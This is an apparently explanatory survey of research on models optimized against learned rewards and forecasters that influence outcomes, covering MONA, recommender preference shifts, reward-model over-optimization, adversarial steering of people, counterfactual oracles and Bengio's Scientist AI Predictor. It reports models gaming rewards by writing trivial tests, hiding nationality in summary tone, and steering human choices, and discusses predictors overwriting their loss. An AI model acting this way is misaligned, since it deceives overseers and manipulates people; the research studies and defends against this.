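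In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that was scored against those test cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write tests that were correct but too simple. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on better tests it had not seen. When training used the same rewards but did not credit the test-writing step for later success, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

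Another model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from the summaries. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, while the version trained one step at a time didn't. That version also learned to do so when the *MONA* experiments replaced the overseer's judgement with a score from a frozen model that read the summary and decided on the loan. Each step was still trained only on its own reward, but the summary's reward now depended on the later decision.

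## Outputs optimized against models of people

The simulated news site's readers followed rules its designers wrote. A developer can instead train a neural network on records of what real people clicked, rated or chose, then optimize outputs to change the reactions it predicts. Some of these outputs may also influence people, but others may rely on errors in the network, as when the delivery cart's policy chose a speed that worked well only in its world model.

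As with a world model, training can pass a gradient through a network that predicts people's reactions, or use the network only to simulate reactions for a reinforcement learner. Either way, a high score from the network doesn't show whether real people would react that way.

### A recommender trained on simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trains a user model to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before a site deploys it. The model estimates a user's next preferences from the lists of items the user has seen and the choices they made. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so an assumed formula turns the estimate into a probability for each item in the next list, and training raises the probability of the item the user actually chose. To simulate a new recommender,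 the program repeatedly has it propose a list, samples a choice from the user model, and adds both to the history.

The researchers then used PPO to train recommenders on these simulated choices. The user model supplied reactions, but no gradient passed through it to the recommender.

Checking the results required knowing users' real preferences, so the "true" users in the tests were also simulated. These users gradually adopt preferences that are more convenient, given the items they expect to see. By design, their choices are less random in two regions of the space of preferences. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving users into one of these regions, much as the newspaper lowered its loss by making bank runs more predictable. A recommender trained for long-term engagement concentrated users' preferences in one region, and one trained only for immediate engagement did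 the same to a lesser degree.

The penalized version adds two terms to engagement. One measures how well the items a user chooses would suit the user's initial preferences. The other measures how well they would suit the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for natural change. Like a path-specific objective, these terms score items by preferences from a default course of events, but the full objective still rewards ordinary engagement.

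The table gives totals over ten steps, all measured on the "true" users.

| Recommender | Trained on | Engagement | Fit with initial preferences | Fit with preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | True users | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | True users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term | User model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Long-term, penalized | True users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
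| Long-term, penalized | User model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

A recommender that learned to influence the user model also influenced the users the model imitated. The long-term recommender trained on the model earned more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users ended up choosing items that suited their earlier preferences less well than under any other recommender. The penalty's effect carried over too, but the penalty lowered engagement considerably. When the recommender was trained on the true users, the drop was almost 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

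The model was less reliable for measuring the damage. For the unpenalized recommender trained on it, the model estimated engagement almost exactly (6.49), but it estimated the fit with the preferences users would have had under random recommendations at 1.48 instead of −1.83. A site that relied on these estimates would have correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but it would have underestimated how far the unpenalized one had shifted users' preferences.

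This experiment can separate real influence from exploitation of the user model, but only for programmed users. The researchers also gave the model the correct choice formula in the main tests, though a wrong formula made little difference to how well it predicted preferences. They acknowledge that real users probably change in more complicated ways, and that they chose a setting that rewards manipulation.

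### Images optimized for a rating model

In training image generators, the gradient can pass through a model of people. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, often in 50 steps. Developers want people to prefer the results. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, points out that a human preference isn't directly differentiable, but a neural network that imitates it is. One such network, the LAION aesthetic predictor, was trained on 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Another, Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), was trained on 798,090 human choices between images.

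Two teams fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion through frozen rating models. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call their method DRaFT, and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, call theirs AlignProp. If R is the predicted rating, x the finished image and θ the generator's parameters, the gradient is

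dR/dθ = dR/dx × dx/dθ

The first factor comes from the rating model and gives the change to each pixel that would raise the rating. The second comes from backpropagating through the steps that removed the noise.

As with SuperMimic, training with derivatives was much faster than score-function training. DRaFT raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method based on REINFORCE. On the same four GPUs, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score that DDPO reached in about 23 hours.

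As with simulated robots, gradients tend to explode over a long chain of steps. Clark and colleagues put a stop-gradient before the last few steps and got better results. The average HPSv2 score was 0.270 before fine-tuning, 0.303 after training through all 50 steps, and 0.347 after training through only the last one. Training through only the last step still changed every step, because the generator uses the same parameters throughout. Prabhudesai and colleagues, by contrast, got higher scores when the gradient passed through ten steps than through one, and higher still when it passed through a random number of steps, up to 50. Neither team's experiments explain the disagreement.

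### Over-optimized images and their remedies

When the gradient passed through every step, AlignProp's generator collapsed within two rounds of training and produced the same image whatever the prompt. DRaFT's images improved at first but eventually became very similar to one another, all with high scores. Generators trained for human preference also added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing, and training on HPSv2 tended to make images more colourful and less like photographs.

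The collapse can happen even if the rating model is right about people. The model scores one image at a time, so a generator that always returns the same excellent picture can have a high average score. People who rated each copy separately might also score it highly. The generator's influence on the model would then transfer perfectly to people, but the generator would still be useless because the objective gives no credit for variety.

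The main remedies limit how far training moves the generator, and none of the remedies described here corrects the rating model's errors. AlignProp randomly varies how many steps the gradient passes through. With DRaFT, Clark and colleagues compared three options: stopping training early, penalizing departures from the original model's predictions, and shrinking the learned parameter changes after training, for example to 75% of their size. The last worked best. They also tried randomly switching off up to 95% of the units in part of the rating model, but this didn't prevent the collapse. They tried rewarding differences between images too, but this could make the images overly stylized. *Text2Stereo* (2025), which fine-tunes a diffusion model to produce matching images for the left and right eye, still relies on AlignProp's method to avoid collapse.

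Clark and colleagues chose among their remedies by training on HPSv2 and testing on PickScore, a second model of human preference. A second model can expose errors that are specific to the first, but not errors that both share. Suppose training raises an image's score to 9, but a second model gives the image 8 and people give it 7. The first model overrates the image by two points, and the second model reveals only one of them. HPSv2 and PickScore are likely to share errors because both are fine-tuned versions of the same network.

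In a related comparison, training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score only about a fifth as much as training on HPSv2 itself. The researchers describe this as transferring fairly well, but most of the gain from training on HPSv2 was specific to that model. Without human ratings, it is unclear how much of this model-specific gain reflects errors and how much reflects real differences in taste between the people whose preferences the two datasets record.

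The evidence for AlignProp is better because Prabhudesai and colleagues asked people to compare its images with those of other generators, collecting 500 responses for each task. People preferred AlignProp's image quality to the original Stable Diffusion's in 79.2% of comparisons and to DDPO's in 82.4%. They also judged that its images matched the prompt better in 65.6% and 63.6% of comparisons, respectively. So some of the improvement was real, but the test doesn't show how much of the predicted gain people saw, or when they would have stopped liking the results of further training. Each comparison also used a single prompt, so people couldn't notice if images for different prompts had started to look alike.

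### Pictures that change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared a model that resembles people with one that doesn't. They used a frozen vision network's gradient to change a photograph, without training a generator, so that the network would classify a dog as a crab, for example. Then they showed the changed pictures to people.

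The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. The researchers kept the changes smaller than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, measured across all pixels. Random changes of that size don't normally affect which animal people see.

The networks had the same architecture, but one was trained as an ordinary image classifier, while others were "robustified" by also training on images altered to fool them. Changes found through the ordinary network strongly affected that network but hardly affected people, and did not steer them toward a chosen animal. With changes found through the best robustified network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular other animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part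 of a real photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect.

This design makes it possible to distinguish real transfer from exploitation, because participants did the same task and the changes had the same limits for both kinds of network. Following the ordinary network's gradient mostly produced changes that exploited that network's weaknesses, while following the robustified network's gradient produced changes that people also responded to. Gaziv and colleagues also tested the pictures on a second copy of each network, trained from a different starting point. Changes that had little effect on people still strongly affected the second copy of the ordinary network. Agreement between similar models is therefore weak evidence of transfer to people, which is also a reason to be cautious about DRaFT's check with a second rating model.

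Even the robustified network was an imperfect model of people, who typically needed changes about twice as large as its second copy did for the same amount of disruption. The effect varied little with viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. It also held up well for photographs from the internet and social media, where the targeted effect was 55%.

Other studies found much weaker effects. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* tested changes too small to turn the picture into a real example of the target. In one experiment with two answer options, people chose the one the change favoured on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network chose it on 85.3%. The effect on people was reliable, but very little of the influence on the network carried over to them.

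*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* questions whether apparent agreement between people and networks reflects shared perception. Its experiments suggest that people often make educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, and from the limited set of answers available. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Participants in Gaziv and colleagues' study also chose from a short list, but the list alone can't explain the results, because the ordinary network's changes had no targeted effect with the same list. Superficial features may still have helped people choose the target after the robustified network's changes. That would affect what we can conclude about human vision, but the changes would still have influenced people's answers.

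### Steering people's choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested how a program could influence a sequence of people's decisions. They fitted a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier events, to records of people playing simple games. Such networks had predicted people's choices more accurately than the baseline models in *Models that learn how humans learn*. The researchers then froze the network and used its simulated choices to train an adversary, a program rewarded for steering the player. They trained it with reinforcement learning, so no gradient passed through the model of people, although that model was differentiable.

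In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. The adversary tried to make them choose one particular square by deciding, before each choice, which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it could influence people only through the timing of rewards. The model of people was based on data from 484 earlier players, and another 157 people played against the trained adversary.

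The researchers also trained an adversary on a network that imitated a Q-learning program instead of people. The table shows how often each kind of player chose the target square.

| Adversary trained on | Q-learning program | Model of people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the Q-learning program | 73.4% | 58.1% | not tested |
| Model of people | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

Without any influence, the expected figure is 50%. The adversary moved the model of people 26.4 percentage points above this and real people 20 points, so about three-quarters of the effect transferred to real people. In the other comparisons, each adversary lost most of its effect against a kind of player it hadn't trained on, which suggests that this success depended on modelling people in particular.

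The missing quarter could come from exploitation of the model, but Dezfouli and colleagues note that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those in the test. Separating the two explanations would have required testing the adversary on new players from the original population.

In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled when the rare symbols appeared but not how many there were, and it received no information about how the current player was doing. People made an average of 11.7 errors against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols appeared at random. The adversary therefore increased errors by about a quarter, though this was only about two more errors over 350 trials.

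In the third game, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary was trained to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot at first, which encouraged people to invest, then returned much less. Another was trained to make the two players' total earnings equal. With real people, both came closer to their goals than a partner that made random repayments, but did slightly worse than they had with the model. The same method can exploit people's trust or produce a fairer result, depending on the reward.

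All three games used short, tightly controlled tasks with little at stake for the players. The results are strong evidence that influence learned on a model can transfer to people in such tasks, but weaker evidence about how well it would work in a long conversation or over months of using a website.

Like a policy trained in a world model, the adversary can lead people into situations that the records don't cover. Dezfouli and colleagues propose the same remedy, collecting fresh data from people and refitting the model, and conjecture that repeating this will often converge on the desired behaviour. Refitting would remove tactics that work only on the model, but it would also make the next adversary better at influencing real people.

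## A predictor whose training ignores its consequences

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary learned to steer people because its reward depended on how a model of people responded. A developer who wants forecasts without steering can keep the effects of the model's outputs out of the training signal, either by hiding some forecasts and training the model only on those, or by training it on a fixed record of the past.

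### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" that learns only from hidden answers. An oracle is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions, such as how much profit a company will make. After each answer, a random draw decides what happens next:

- With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real result, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule, and gives the oracle that score as its reward.
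- Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

If I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the real result and o is the answer, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

Only erased answers can earn a reward, and an erased answer can't affect F. The scoring rule's guarantee of honesty therefore applies again, and the best answer is the expected result if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world doesn't influence the reward, so the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies vanishes. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) explains that the design also works without a reward, using a simple sequence predictor.

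The oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. For the newspaper, it would forecast 0.36, and printing that forecast would raise the real probability of a run to 0.504. This makes the oracle less accurate when its forecasts are seen, but useful for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. In Hudson's intensive-care example, suppose that patients get no extra care if the hospital doesn't see a forecast, and 90% of them die as a result. The oracle then forecasts 90%, which is above the hospital's threshold, so patients whose forecasts the hospital does see get extra care, and 20% of them die.

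The main drawback is that little of the data is usable. Estimating a frequency of 36% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,300 outcomes. If the system erases 1% of its answers, the newspaper has to produce about 230,000 forecasts to get that many. In the hospital, erasing 1% of forecasts means that ten in every thousand such patients miss extra care, which leads to about seven more deaths. The questions must also have answers that a machine can check. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure.

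*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its answer. People can then read every real answer, but the result depends on how well that model predicts a world without the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people saw it, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not. For example, if a company would make 6 when its forecast is hidden, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true.

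The experiment confirms what the oracle learns to predict, but it couldn't have revealed manipulation. Profits in the experiment have no random component, so a self-confirming forecast already has zero error. Even an oracle scored on its published answers could not have reduced its error by distorting them further.

Hiding an oracle's forecast can fail to isolate the outcome from forecasts if people see another oracle's forecast instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The same problem can arise by accident if two newspapers each run an oracle and independently hide 1% of its forecasts, and savers who miss one newspaper's forecast react to the other's. Each oracle then trains on banks whose savers almost always saw the rival forecast,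 so both oracles' forecasts end up close to 0.60, the self-confirming forecast, instead of 0.36.

### Training on a fixed record

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, remove live outcomes from training altogether. Their design, the Scientist AI Predictor, works as follows:

1. The developer collects a fixed dataset D and labels every record. Measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that somebody made a claim, such as "Company X stated that its product is safe". Whether the product is safe remains a separate, unknown statement.
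2. The developer chooses a prior P₀, which assigns a starting probability to every causal model of the world, with higher probabilities for simpler models. Updating on the data gives the Bayesian posterior, P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D), which is the probability of statement y given x and everything in the dataset.
3. Training adjusts a neural network Q to match the posterior. Its objective J is zero if Q agrees with the posterior on every question and positive otherwise.

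The labels in the first step are meant to keep the network from imitating the goals and biases of the people who wrote the text. Bengio and colleagues state what this labelling must achieve but give no algorithm for it. The posterior is also far too complex to compute exactly, so training can only approximate it.

In "consequence-invariant" training, the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing among checkpoints (saved versions of the model) must not favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired.

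The formal version uses symmetry. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the predictor with its answers rearranged in the same way. The objective must satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ)

and an update from σQ to σQ′ must be as probable as one from Q to Q′. If two futures are equally probable beforehand, training can't depend on which of them a predictor would bring about.

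Their example is a point that moves one step left or right along a line. The probability of a step to the right equals the published prediction, as long as the prediction is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every prediction in that range comes true. Left and right are interchangeable beforehand. A predictor with this symmetry that gives a probability of 3/4 for a step right from −5 must also give 3/4 for a step left from +5, so it can't drive the point to +10 from both sides. It could still drive the point to 0, because swapping left and right leaves that behaviour unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also require only the training process to be symmetric, since an imperfect network will make some errors that favour one side.

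The symmetry gives less protection when outcomes aren't interchangeable, such as a bank run with a probability of 36% and no bank run with a probability of 64%. An honest forecast then depends mainly on the objective having its minimum at the posterior.

### Forecasting effects without a reward for causing them

The Predictor can still forecast its own influence. Bengio and colleagues treat a published prediction as an intervention, meaning an action that sets a variable from outside. The query

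Q(run | do(published forecast = 0.80))

asks how probable a run is if the newspaper prints 0.80. The correct answer is 0.68. Training can reward the network for getting this right, but no training signal passes back through the published forecast to reward it for causing runs. To provide examples, they suggest deliberately creating small cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

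One way to build such an objective uses a stop-gradient, written sg:

J = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The network learns its explanations of the past only from the record, and its predictions about the future build on those explanations. The loss on future predictions can't change the explanations. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet analysed whether this restriction is enough to satisfy the formal symmetry condition.

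A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that remains correct once people read it:

q = Q(run | do(published forecast = q))

This gives 0.60 for the newspaper. In the curved version of the example, where a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would come true, the scaffold can choose 10% because it leads to the fewest runs. This choice steers the outcome, but by an explicit rule that people can inspect.

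The scaffold can also withhold a forecast, using the Predictor as a guardrail. The Predictor estimates the probability p of a specified harm with and without publication, and the scaffold publishes nothing if publication would raise the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. Printing 0.60 raises the probability of a run from 0.36 to 0.60, which raises its log-odds by 0.98, so with a threshold of 0.5 the newspaper would not print the forecast. The guardrail can therefore prevent the extra runs that an honest forecast causes, which a stop-gradient cannot do.

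These rules can go wrong even if the Predictor is honest. When no forecast comes true, as in the intensive-care example, Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing one that misses by about as little as possible. In that example the choice is 70%, which misses by 20 points because the hospital withholds extra care, while any higher forecast misses by more than 50. If the hospital also withholds extra care when it gets no forecast, the guardrail detects no added harm. It would be better for the scaffold to query the Predictor for mortality with and without extra care, since training gives the Predictor no reward for distorting either answer.

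### The safety bound

Training may never reach the exact posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a theorem about imperfect predictors. They fix a harmful event, such as the system's escape from human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never publishing anything. Then they group predictors into bands with similar losses. At every step of training,

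probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share in each band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all bands. If R is one in a billion, the bound is one in a million when C is 1,000, but when C is a billion the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

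The safety argument therefore depends on R and C being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial turns in conversations with each of 100 users. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

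They use this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one network's mistakes may be far from independent. For instance, a single learned tendency to underestimate the harm of flattery could cause thousands of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors hardly change the loss.

The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so it would concentrate on them only by accident. This could happen if features that help reduce the loss also happen to identify dangerous predictors.

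In practice, no one can calculate R or C directly. Sampling random networks reveals little about the loss bands that matter most, because they almost never have losses as low as trained ones. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. They leave empirical validation and bounds for specific threats to future work.

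The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. It also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the dataset doesn't reveal. Even with the exact posterior, the guardrail might fail if many acceptable answers together cause a large harm. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the guardrail is adequate.

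### Influence that training never rewarded

Hudson lists four ways in which forecasters might learn to manipulate outcomes even if no gradient passes through those outcomes:

- The model searches for the forecast with the best expected score.
- Selection pressures other than gradient descent, such as population-based training or economic competition, favour manipulative models.
- The model learns from historical data alone, then generalizes to a setting where it can influence outcomes.
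- Developers create powerful models by a process that doesn't use gradients.

Search and generalization are hard to rule out because different rules can fit the same historical data. The newspaper's model might report how often runs happen without a forecast, the number that will be right once printed, or the number that will score best once printed. On records from before the newspaper printed any forecasts, all three rules give 0.36. Once readers see the forecasts, they give 0.36, 0.60 and 0.80, respectively. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that a predictor blind to its own influence would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default. Bengio and colleagues' queries about interventions narrow the possibilities by training the network on cases where predictions affect outcomes.

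Alignment researchers disagree about whether a network trained only on past data would learn to use its influence on the world. Some argue that it wouldn't, because a language model guessing the next word of a text written years ago can't improve the guess by changing the world. Training might produce a model that searches for better ways to analyse the text, but a flaw in that search would lead to bad guesses rather than manipulation. On this view, a network that can't plan actions in the real world would be simpler and would predict just as well.

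Critics reply that a network can learn behaviours that training never rewarded. To predict text in general, it has to model planning, deception and security flaws, because people write about them. It might then gain the ability to plan as a by-product. If the simplest network that predicts well also has a goal of its own, it could predict accurately during training and pursue the goal later. Defenders find this plausible for a robot that has to plan to do its job, but less so for a predictor. They are less sure about another risk, that a predictor might simulate a manipulative person in such detail that it carries out the manipulation.

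The main disagreement is over whether a network can learn to predict planners without also learning to plan its own outputs. Both sides rely mainly on intuitions about which networks are simple.

Bengio and colleagues don't try to rule out such a planner, but they argue that it would be dangerous only if its harm estimates had a coordinated pattern of errors, and that their bound covers this pattern whatever its cause. Their design also includes a component that explains predictions in plain language. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement in the explanation, and inconsistent probabilities raise the loss, so a planner would tend to show up in the explanations or in the loss. They accept that this check could miss beliefs that the network can't express in words.

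Training without gradients carries a risk even with fixed labels. Let f(θ) be the loss that the program should calculate and F(θ) the number that the computer records. The two differ if running the model corrupts the computer's memory. In an attack called row-hammer, for example, rapid access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. Trial and error compares values of F, so it would keep a corruption that lowers only F. Backpropagation calculates the derivative of f, so it doesn't systematically strengthen such a corruption. This partly answers Wei Dai's concern about a model that overwrites its own recorded loss, but a model that already had that goal might still overwrite it.

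### Checkpoints and the next dataset

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, write that consequence-invariant training removes the Predictor's incentives to manipulate people or acquire influence. This is true of the training objective, but if somebody also judges the Predictor by its live results, influence can still improve those results.

Choosing checkpoints by live results therefore lets the model's effect on the world influence training again. Suppose the newspaper has fixed records in which 60% of banks suffered runs, and two checkpoints that forecast 0.58 and 0.62. Their losses on these records are equal, but in use the second checkpoint has a lower loss (0.238 against 0.242) because its higher forecast makes runs more predictable. About 8,000 live forecasts from each checkpoint would be enough to detect the difference. If the developer keeps the better checkpoint, trains new variants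 of it and repeats the comparison, the forecast will drift towards 0.80.

Krueger and colleagues' simulations and Hudson's experiment support removing such signals, but they don't show whether that would be enough for a much more capable model.

Bengio and colleagues prohibit choosing checkpoints by their errors after deployment, and allow only measures based on the fixed dataset. But the rule restricts only the developer. If several companies follow it and customers stay with whichever predictor has the best live record, competition will still favour predictors that influence the outcomes they predict.

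The rules allow a later training run to use observations made after deployment. As with other retraining, the new model gets no credit for what the old one caused, but the old forecasts still affect the new labels. If the records don't include the forecasts that savers saw, the forecasts of the newspaper's successive models will move from 0.36 towards 0.60. Including the forecasts in the records lets the model learn how savers respond to them.

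Selection can favour influence on outcomes even when the developer looks only at losses on recorded data. Suppose model A printed a forecast of 0.60 and 60% of its banks had runs, while model B printed 0.80 and 68% of its banks did. The developer trains a successor to each model on that model's own records. A's successor forecasts 0.60 and has a loss of 0.240, while B's forecasts 0.68 and has a loss of 0.218. If the developer keeps the successor with the lower loss, B's successor is chosen because of B's earlier exaggeration. Scoring both successors on the combined records, with equal numbers of banks from each, removes this advantage. In those records 64% of banks had runs, and both forecasts differ from that rate by 0.04, so their losses are equal.

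The developer could also take new records only from banks whose forecasts the newspaper withheld, as with the counterfactual oracle. The forecasts can't affect those labels if savers don't react to forecasts about other banks. But the newspaper would have to keep withholding forecasts for as long as the developer needed new data.
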